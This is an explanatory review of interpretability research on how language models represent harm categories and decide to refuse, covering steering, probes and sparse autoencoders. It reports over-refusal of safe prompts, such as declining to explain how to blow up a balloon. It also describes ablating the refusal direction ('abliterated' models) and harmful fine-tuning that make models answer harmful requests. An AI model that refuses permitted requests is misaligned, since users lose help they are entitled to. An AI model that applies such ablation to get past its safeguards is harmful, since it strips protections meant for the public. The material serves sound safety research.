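# How language models internally group harmful requests, and what the grouping explains about refusals

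## Background: refusals, harm categories and directions inside a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers who release such models as chat assistants usually train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware or for help in hurting someone. The training mostly works, but it also has unintended effects. Models refuse harmless requests that slightly resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. They answer harmful requests that have been reworded in the right way, and a prompt reworded like this is called a jailbreak. They also start to refuse requests involving kinds of harm that were not in their training examples.

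One recent experiment showed two of these effects together. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda or targeted persuasion. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its share of unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests also fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although every training example had been about politics. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill weeds, refusals rose from 2% to 74%.

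This is odd if refusal training teaches a list of forbidden topics, because propaganda has little to do with malware, and neither has anything to do with weeds. However, López-Ávila and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the gain in safety from the rise in over-refusal. Qwen3-8B had also already gone through instruction training, so the political examples may only have brought out a tendency to refuse that the model already had.

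One way to explain such results is to look at how the model represents harm internally. It might have a single general idea of "harmful". Training that strengthens the link between that idea and refusal for one kind of request should then strengthen it for all kinds, and the model may also refuse harmless prompts that weakly activate the idea. Or it might represent each kind of harm separately, so that training on propaganda requests should not affect how it handles malware requests. Or the kinds might form a tree, with phishing close to identity theft, both under fraud, and fraud under a more general category. Training would then spread most between closely related kinds. Finally, the model might be reacting to alarming words and the general look of a request, with no grouping of harms involved.

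### How refusal training works

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to pair harmful requests with refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary requests and answers, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, could find no open dataset of this kind, so they built one. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke bad answers and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. They also turned each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. Then they added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make LLaMA 7B much less harmful, but with 2,000 the model was over-cautious on more than half of 50 safe test prompts.

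In their results, models trained on the question form complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instruction form. This suggests that the models did not simply learn that burglary is off limits, because that lesson should apply to both forms.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models to refuse with even fewer examples, using 1,024 ordinary ones and 256 refusals. They started from base models, which have had no instruction training, so that their own data would account for most of the behaviour. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. But it also answered only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and it apologised and declined when asked how to blow up a balloon.

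A developer can also do the job with a reward. The model produces a response, a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the classic version the score depends on whether the model correctly complied or refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scores the content of the answer instead:

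$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.2$ gets a reward of 0.2. A safe, partly helpful overview with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.7$ gets 0.7, so training favors it over the other two.

OpenAI made the change because classic refusal training had made models rely heavily on a prompt's apparent intent. Its earlier model o3 gave full figures for igniting a firework material by electricity when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same figures when the wording was blunter. OpenAI's pipeline also assigns every safety-related prompt to a category, such as "Erotic" or "Privacy", and the model learns to reason over the written rules for each category. If a model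 of this kind sorts harms into categories, it may have learned them partly from its developer's policy. That explanation is much less likely to apply to Kim and Kim's models, whose 256 refusals came with no written rules.

### What a list of harms looks like

Several of the studies that look inside models take their harm categories from CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. CatQA has 11 categories, each with 5 subcategories of 10 questions. The researchers drew the categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited in their policies, and wrote the questions with the help of a language model that had no safety training.

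| Harm category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | theft and robbery; drugs; weapons; cybercrime; human trafficking |
| Child abuse | neglect; physical abuse; psychological and emotional abuse; online predation; sexual exploitation content |
| Hate, harassment and violence | cyberbullying; hatred based on race or ethnicity; religious intolerance; violence based on gender; extremism and terrorism |
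| Malware and viruses | ransomware; spyware; adware; trojans; malicious software in general |
| Physical harm | weapon making; self-harm; unsafe practices; assault and battery; handling of hazardous materials |
| Economic harm | investment scams; employment scams; financial fraud; market manipulation; theft of intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | phishing; identity theft; scamming; counterfeiting; false advertising |
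| Adult content | erotic text; pornography; nude images; adult humour; sexually explicit dialogue |
| Political campaigning | lobbying; activism; election advertising; partisan commentary; political misinformation |
| Privacy violation | surveillance; location tracking; data theft; deepfakes; doxxing |
| Tailored financial advice | tax planning; retirement planning; debt management; personal investment; real estate |

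This is a list of policy categories, and moral reasoning alone would not produce it. Child abuse is a grave wrong on almost any moral view. But people pay professionals for tailored financial advice, and a company presumably restricts it because bad advice from a chatbot could lead to a lawsuit. Lobbying and adult humour are legal, and many people think them harmless. Moral psychologists instead sort wrongs by basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty.

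A category's label is also a poor guide to what researchers put in it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' financial advice category includes questions about how to exploit tax loopholes and weaknesses in financial regulation. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same category but illustrates it with a request for a plan to put all of one's savings into a single meme stock, which is foolish but wrongs nobody except perhaps the person asking.

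Some of the categories overlap. Weapons appear under illegal activity and weapon making under physical harm, while investment scams appear under economic harm and scamming under fraud. If a model represents economic harm and fraud similarly, this overlap may be part of the reason. Models also refuse some categories more often than others. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looked for categories that its models refused more than 80% of the time, and only 7 of the 11 qualified.

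### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, several thousand of them in a model of 8 billion parameters. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and they call the numbers at one layer and one token an activation. In symbols, if $z^{l-1}$ is the activation that enters layer $l$,

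$$z'^{\,l} = z^{l-1} + \text{attention}(z^{l-1}), \qquad z^{l} = z'^{\,l} + \text{MLP}(z'^{\,l})$$

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers can use what an early layer added unless another layer cancels it.

Reading activations requires access to the model's weights. Most published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, meaning models anyone can download, that have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may group harms in the same way, but these studies can't show whether they do.

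An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the working assumption of this research is that many properties correspond to directions in that space: move along the direction and the property increases. The usual way to find one is difference-in-means. Park and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that match in topic and form but differ in intent. One prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and its twin asks the same about heirloom tomatoes. They recorded the activation $x(p)$ at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

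$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(p)$$

Features shared by both requests in a pair, such as concealment, indoor growing or the phrase "write me a plan", should largely cancel out. With 100 pairs for one harm category, $v$ is that category's harmfulness direction.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts about fraud give (5, 4, 2) and (7, 4, 2), and their harmless twins give (1, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 2). The averages are (6, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 2), so

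$$v_{\text{fraud}} = (6,4,2) - (2,1,2) = (4, 3, 0)$$

The length of this vector is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6, 0).

To measure how far a new prompt lies along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which is called projection. A prompt at (5, 3, 7) scores $5 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6 + 7 \times 0 = 5.8$. The harmful average scores 7.2 and the harmless average 2.2, so the new prompt is closer to the harmful average. The 7 doesn't affect the score because the direction's third number is 0.

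Now suppose the same procedure for self-harm gives (4, 0, 3), also of length 5. Cosine similarity measures how far the two directions point the same way, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite):

$$\cos(v_{\text{fraud}}, v_{\text{self-harm}}) = \frac{4 \times 4 + 3 \times 0 + 0 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.64$$

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2, unremarkable in three dimensions, would indicate a real overlap.

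Some of the overlap may come from whatever all harms have in common. Park and colleagues estimate a general direction $g$ from prompt pairs pooled across every category, and remove it from each category's direction by subtracting the projection (here $\hat{g}$ is $g$ scaled to length 1):

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{g})\,\hat{g}$$

The part they subtract is the shared harm component, and the remainder is the category residual. If $g$ in the example is (4, 0, 0), the residual is (0, 3, 0) for fraud and (0, 0, 3) for self-harm. The cosine between these is 0, so the two categories share only the general harm component. A third category, economic harm at (4, 3, 1), has a residual of (0, 3, 1), and its cosine with the fraud residual is 0.95.

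The directions and their residuals let us measure how a model groups harmful requests. If the model represents harm as a single concept, the residuals should be tiny. If it represents unrelated kinds of harm, the full directions should have cosines near 0. If it nests the categories in a tree, the residuals of related categories should cluster, as those for fraud and economic harm do here.

### Reading a model and changing it

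A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each CatQA subcategory. Probe $k$ computes

$$f_k(x) = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

where $w_k$ is a direction learned from examples, $b_k$ sets the threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On the residual stream the probes reached an average accuracy of 0.89 on test prompts from the same sources. But the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, while CatQA has a strong house style: the 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print all begin "How can I". A probe could do well by recognising the style. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes into one harm detector and tried it on other datasets, average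 accuracy fell to 0.60, not far above guessing.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training its probe only on harmful prompts, so the probe has to distinguish one kind of harm from another. It covers ten categories from a different taxonomy. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt from the category above a random prompt from outside it, ranges from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. The average was already 0.903 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that a probe can score well from vocabulary alone. High scores therefore may not show that the model has distinct categories of harm.

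Even a probe that detects real harmfulness shows only that the model has this information, not that the model uses it to refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that, after harmful fine-tuning, three code-writing models complied with about 97 to 98% of the harmful requests in a test set, while probes on their later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with scores above 0.97.

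To test whether behaviour depends on a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In steering, they add the direction to the activations. In the example, adding (4, 3, 0) to the average harmless fraud prompt, (2, 1, 2), gives the harmful average, (6, 4, 2). If the model then starts refusing harmless requests, the direction affects refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made models refuse harmless instructions this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

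The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. Park and colleagues steered two models at a strength of 0.25 but needed 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hardly reacted to less, so the size of an effect in one model is a poor guide to its size in another. Strong enough steering can also disrupt a model whatever the direction, so careful studies compare against random directions.

Ablation is the reverse operation. It subtracts an activation's projection onto the direction, leaving no component along it. The prompt at (5, 3, 7) becomes (0.36, −0.48, 7), which scores 0 on the fraud direction. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on the component the researchers removed.

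If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the result is harder to interpret. When Shah and colleagues ablated all 55 of their harm directions, the share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.91. The model may never have used those directions. Or it may hold the same information in more than one place, because when they removed a subcategory's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, that probe was accurate too. Shah and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

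Probes and difference-in-means both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of features, with only a few of them active at once:

$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For Gemma-2-2B, Yeo and colleagues used an SAE with 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Researchers usually name a feature by asking a language model to summarise the texts on which it is most active, but a name like "violence" can be wrong or too simple. Yeo and colleagues therefore relied little on the names. They turned features up or down and checked whether the model still refused. Any part of a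 harm signal that falls into $\epsilon$ does not appear among the features.

Most of this work also risks confusing harmfulness with refusal. Park and colleagues, for example, kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This gives clean data, but the resulting direction separates refused prompts from answered ones just as well as it separates harmful from harmless. A harmfulness direction and a refusal direction may be different, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Telling them apart requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

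## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may answer a request for malware because it did not recognise the request as harmful, or it may fail to refuse even though its activations clearly represented the request as harmful. The reply looks the same in both cases. Similarly, a model may refuse a harmless request because it mistook the request for a harmful one, or it may refuse even though its activations represented the request as harmless.

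Recognition here means that a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever the model writes next. Refusal means that the model declines the request. On most prompts, a model refuses the requests it recognises as harmful and answers the others, so a direction in its activations computed from ordinary prompts could represent either recognition or refusal.

### One direction that controls refusal

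*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) gave the first strong result about refusal, but it did not separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. For each of a range of chat models, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gives a direction in its activation space. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. After the researchers removed this direction from the activations, the models refused less often and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction produced refusals, as the previous section described, so Arditi and colleagues concluded that it is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

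An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it was surprising that removing a single direction could stop a model from refusing. Others soon removed the direction permanently from the weights of popular open models and published the results, known as abliterated models. Researchers now use these models for comparison, to see what remains in a model that no longer refuses.

Later work has revised the account. Researchers named the "refusal direction" for what happens when they add or remove it, but it could equally represent harmfulness and trigger refusal as a result. The direction also affects more than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing it lowered the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 61.1 to 52.8 on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Other directions might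 also control refusal, since an experiment that switches it on and off with one direction doesn't rule them out.

### Two places in the prompt

Chat software wraps each user message in a template, which adds a few tokens after the message to mark the end of the user's turn. These closing tokens are the same for every request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing tokens were missing, even though the request itself was intact. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at the closing tokens, after the model has read the request.

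They therefore compared the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position they built two reference clusters, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They could then score any other activation $x$ by which cluster it resembled more:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

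Each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster. A positive score groups the request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score with the answered harmless ones.

The informative cases are the model's mistakes. If a position carries information about harmfulness, a harmful request should land among the harmful ones even when the model answered it. If the position carries the decision, the same request should land among the answered ones. Zhao and colleagues found one pattern at each position:

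| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered it | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | answered harmless | refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by harmfulness, while those a few tokens later group by whether the model is about to refuse. This result held in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers checked the neighbouring tokens, they found that the last token of the instruction was the only one where activations grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models.

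Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own interpretation. The end of the prompt may also encode harmfulness, and the model's assessment may have changed by that point. If so, a harmful request that the model answered would be grouped with harmless ones because the model had wrongly classified it as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out, so they then used steering.

The team took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so steering alone did not at first show whether the two directions represented different things. The team needed a task in which recognising harm and deciding to refuse would lead to different words.

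In the researchers' reply inversion task, the prompt states what a user wants, for example to make a cake, and asks whether the request could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it has to report harm with an agreeable word and harmlessness with a word that sounds like a refusal. For the cake, the unsteered model answers "No". It answers "Certainly" after the researchers add the harmfulness direction, but still generally answers "No" after they add the refusal direction. For a user who wants to make a bomb, the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this answer to "No".

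This experiment gives stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction produces refusals on ordinary requests but "Certainly" on the inverted question, so it must change something closer to an assessment of the request, rather than just making refusing words more likely. The refusal direction produces "No" for both the bomb and the cake, which is more simply explained by negative words becoming more likely than by a changed assessment. A changed assessment would mean that the model now judged the bomb harmless, which would be an odd effect for a refusal direction.

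A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* argued that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question at all. The authors agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by drawing out the tokens that models learned to use when refusing. They expected that, without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

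In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1, according to the slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The two signals also respond differently to training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed but their harmfulness signal stayed almost the same, much as with the code-writing models in the previous section. They used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a request based on the cluster it falls in at the end of the instruction. It works best against some of the jailbreaks covered in a later section.

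Other researchers treat the gap between the signals as a fault to repair. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a model is more likely to refuse when it detects harm.

The last token of the prompt holds information about both harmfulness and refusal, though, so the two are not neatly split between tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reads its refusal score from that token's activation, and its ten harm categories can be read from the same activation.

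### The same activations, read in two ways

If recognition is separate from refusal, it should survive in models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). The models were a base, an instruction-trained and an abliterated version from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3).

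Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction for each model to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones mostly did not, so a classifier using only the final punctuation scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the punctuation before fitting the directions, which reached an average AUROC of 0.982. Abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the instruction-trained models they came from, so removing refusal had almost no effect on the recognition of harm.

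The directions also distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones when the harmful prompts came from two collections not used to fit them. The average AUROC on these collections was at least 0.975 even when the safe prompts were XSTest's, which contain alarming words, so the directions are unlikely to be detecting only such words. They may still rely partly on sentence form, since most XSTest prompts are questions and most of the harmful prompts are commands.

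AUROC also overstates how well a detector works in practice, because it measures only how well the detector ranks prompts, without fixing a threshold. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged, the directions caught about 80% of the harmful ones. This may partly explain why the combined probes of Shah and colleagues, which had to classify each prompt as harmful or not, did so much worse on new datasets.

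The base models did about as well as the others, although they had received no chat training. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, found the same in two model families and suggested that models learn to separate harmful requests during pretraining, when they learn to predict ordinary text. This is plausible, since telling a bomb recipe from a cake recipe would help a model predict news reports, court records and forum arguments.

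In Gemma 3, later training moved the information that identifies harmful prompts to a different direction. At the 1% false-alarm threshold, a direction fitted to the base model caught 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-trained model, while a freshly fitted direction caught 75.1%. In the other three families, the base model's direction worked nearly as well on the instruction-trained model.

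A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, looked at the same transition in OLMo, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Steering the finished chat model with harm directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, while directions from after pretraining had a much larger one. The model may therefore learn to recognise harm mostly during pretraining, and later training may connect that recognition to its behaviour.

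Llorente-Saguer also found a problem with speaking of "the" harm direction. Each token has its own activation, which is a list of numbers, so a researcher who wants one list per prompt has to choose how to get it. One option is to use the last token's activation, as Arditi and colleagues did. Another is max-pooling, which takes the largest value at each position in the list across all tokens. For a prompt with two tokens whose activations are (1, 5) and (4, 2), max-pooling gives (4, 5).

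In the four instruction-trained models, these two options gave directions about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.3), although the prompts, chat template and layer were the same. Both directions were good detectors, and each also worked on activations read the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

Two very different directions can both detect harm, as a small example shows. Suppose that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by (3, 1) on average. The directions (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.95) are about 73 degrees apart, but harmful prompts score 3 higher on the first and about 1.85 higher on the second. Either direction could therefore separate the groups if the prompts within each group are similar enough.

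Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction and fitted new ones. Detection dropped sharply on last-token activations, from 0.999 to 0.601 in Llama 3.2, but changed by at most 0.02 on max-pooled activations. How much of the harm signal the removal appears to erase therefore depends on which activations are tested.

A harmfulness direction therefore depends on how the activations are read as well as on the model. Cosines between directions from different studies mean little unless the studies read activations in the same way. The model may not use such a direction, since a max-pooled list like (4, 5) in the example need not match the activation at any token.

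This also weakens one piece of Zhao and colleagues' evidence. Their two directions come from different tokens, so some of the distance between them could be due to token position. Llorente-Saguer takes the 73 degrees as further support for separate recognition and refusal, because the last-token direction is known to control refusal, but also says that the measurement can't distinguish two features from two views of one feature. The reply inversion task is better evidence because it compares the directions' effects.

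### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They say that they can't listen to an audio file, that a question lacks the details needed to answer it, or that they have no childhood to remember. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether all these refusals use the same direction. They collected 11 kinds of request that a model might decline and computed a direction for each from 32 such requests and 32 harmless ones, at a token just before the reply. Six of the kinds, measured in Gemma-2-9B-IT, show the pattern of cosines:

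| | Hate speech | Help with crime | Professional advice | Treats the model as human | Incomplete request | Beyond its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Help with crime | | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Professional advice | | | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Treats the model as human | | | | 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Incomplete request | | | | | 1 | 0.63 |
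| Beyond its abilities | | | | | | 1 |

Across all 11 kinds, the cosine between two kinds' directions is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from fresh examples of the same kind, its cosine with the original was usually 0.95 or higher, so the differences between kinds are not sampling noise. The directions fall into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for unclear or impossible requests. The source of the prompts doesn't fully explain this grouping, because one set of safety requests came from the same benchmark as the incomplete requests, yet its direction had a cosine of 0.88 with the hate speech direction and 0.55 with the incomplete-request direction.

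A cosine of 0.5 between two of these directions may mean very little, because nearly all of them start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two sides that leave the harmless corner would meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing special in common. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crime is well above this baseline, which indicates a shared component. The cosine of 0.42 between hate speech and incomplete requests is below the baseline, so it isn't evidence of one.

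Steering gives better evidence that the kinds are related. Joad and colleagues added each direction in turn while three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. In almost every case, stronger steering made the models refuse more of both. Some directions needed stronger steering than others, but they produced similar combinations of refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma, adding the crime direction at a strength of 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed a strength of 60 to produce nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which had hardly any effect on refusal rates.

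Steering the models along these directions changed how they refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand the question. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it said it was an AI and couldn't steal anything. In Gemma, this second direction produced refusals about the model's own limits on all 25 test prompts, even though all of them were harmful. This effect was weaker in the other two models, where the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

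The results of removing directions were less uniform. Joad and colleagues removed one direction, derived from safety prompts, while Gemma responded to requests that it had previously refused. The refusals of hate speech and crime disappeared, but between 34% and 45% of refusals remained for the four kinds of unclear or impossible request. So a safety direction accounted for more than half of the refusals that had nothing to do with safety.

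The outcome also depended heavily on which prompts were used to compute the direction. In a separate test on Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, and less than 4% for most kinds. Removing a direction averaged over a mixture of kinds turned far more refusals into answers.

Almost any of these directions can cause refusals, yet hardly any single one is needed for them. Both can be true if each direction combines a shared part with a part of its own. Suppose the first number of an activation stands for refusal in general, the second for crime and the third for advice. The crime direction is then (1, 1, 0). Adding it to any activation raises the first number, so adding enough of it will make the model refuse any request. If an advice request has the activation (4, 0, 4), ablating the crime direction turns this into (2, −2, 4).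 The first number drops only from 4 to 2, which may still be enough for a refusal. An average of the directions for many kinds of request would lie closer to (1, 0, 0), and ablating it would remove most of the general refusal part.

Joad and colleagues looked for such a shared part with sparse autoencoders. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. Some of this overlap could be trivial, because a list of 1,000 may include features that barely distinguish the two groups. They then ran a stricter test with only the top 10 features for each kind. Steering with the average of these features raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, as steering with the full directions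 had, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

The shared features don't have one clear meaning either. The language model used for labelling labelled one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the data, and "Unsupported modality request" when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

In one check, the team computed a direction by contrasting harmless requests that models had refused with harmless requests that models had answered. Because both groups are harmless, this direction should mostly reflect refusal. Its cosine with the usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, was only about 0.1. If the usual direction reflected only refusal, the two should have been much closer. The refused harmless requests gave a less stable direction, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the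 result suggests that the usual "refusal direction" also reflects a good deal of harmfulness or topic, even just before the reply.

This is compatible with the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because a wrongly refused request can lie nearer to the refused harmful cluster than to the other one without lying in the same direction.

### How the wording varies with the harm

The studies so far look inside small open models, but the wording of refusals can be studied in commercial models too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models word their refusals, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 200 harmful prompts across 14 harm categories and used GPT-5.5 to label the replies, after checking its labels against human annotators'.

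Models declined 77% of harmful requests. The rate was 95% for violent crimes but 47% for specialised advice. In 70% of refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality. In another 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited its own rules and in 1% it cited a lack of ability. The ethical reasons don't show that recognising harm caused the refusals, because a model can learn to give such a reason as part of the wording of a refusal.

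The wording also differed by category. Li and colleagues compared the categories by how often each model apologised, expressed concern, criticised the request or offered an alternative, and found five clusters:

- sexual and violent harms
- non-violent misuse
- intellectual property
- specialised advice
- suicide and self-harm

Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and apology and the least criticism, though about 40% still presented the request as wrong. Refusals about sexual and violent harms were the most explicit and the least likely to include useful alternative help.

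A yes-or-no signal could not produce these differences. Some information about the kind of harm has to reach the part of the model that writes the reply, which fits the finding that harm categories are readable at the last token of the prompt. But the clusters may reflect developers' choices more than any grouping the models formed on their own. A developer that wants gentle replies to people in crisis will train for them regardless of how the model groups those requests internally.

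The wording of refusals also changes over time, which affects how researchers measure them. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues compared, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. In early work on refusal directions, researchers often counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. Joad and colleagues compared that method with human labels on XSTest and found 90% agreement, compared with 96% for a trained classifier. If the refusal direction mainly promotes familiar refusing words, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, directions from older models may partly reflect apologetic wording that newer models rarely use.

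### Cones of refusal directions

Joad and colleagues got their directions by averaging over prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for theirs by optimisation. They adjusted a vector in small steps until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these requirements. Each region is a cone built from perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

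$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With $N = 2$ this cone is a quarter of a plane, and with $N = 3$ it is shaped like the corner of a room. The $\lambda_i$ can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tried. As the dimension grew, more of these directions worked poorly. This decline was slower in larger Qwen models, which have more room for perpendicular directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

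A cone does not by itself prove that refusal has several parts. Suppose refusal depended only on the direction (1, 0). The directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) are perpendicular, but both overlap with (1, 0), so both would affect refusal, as would every direction between them. In five dimensions, each edge of such a cone could overlap with the true direction by only about 0.45, so we would expect it to work less well, much like the decline observed.

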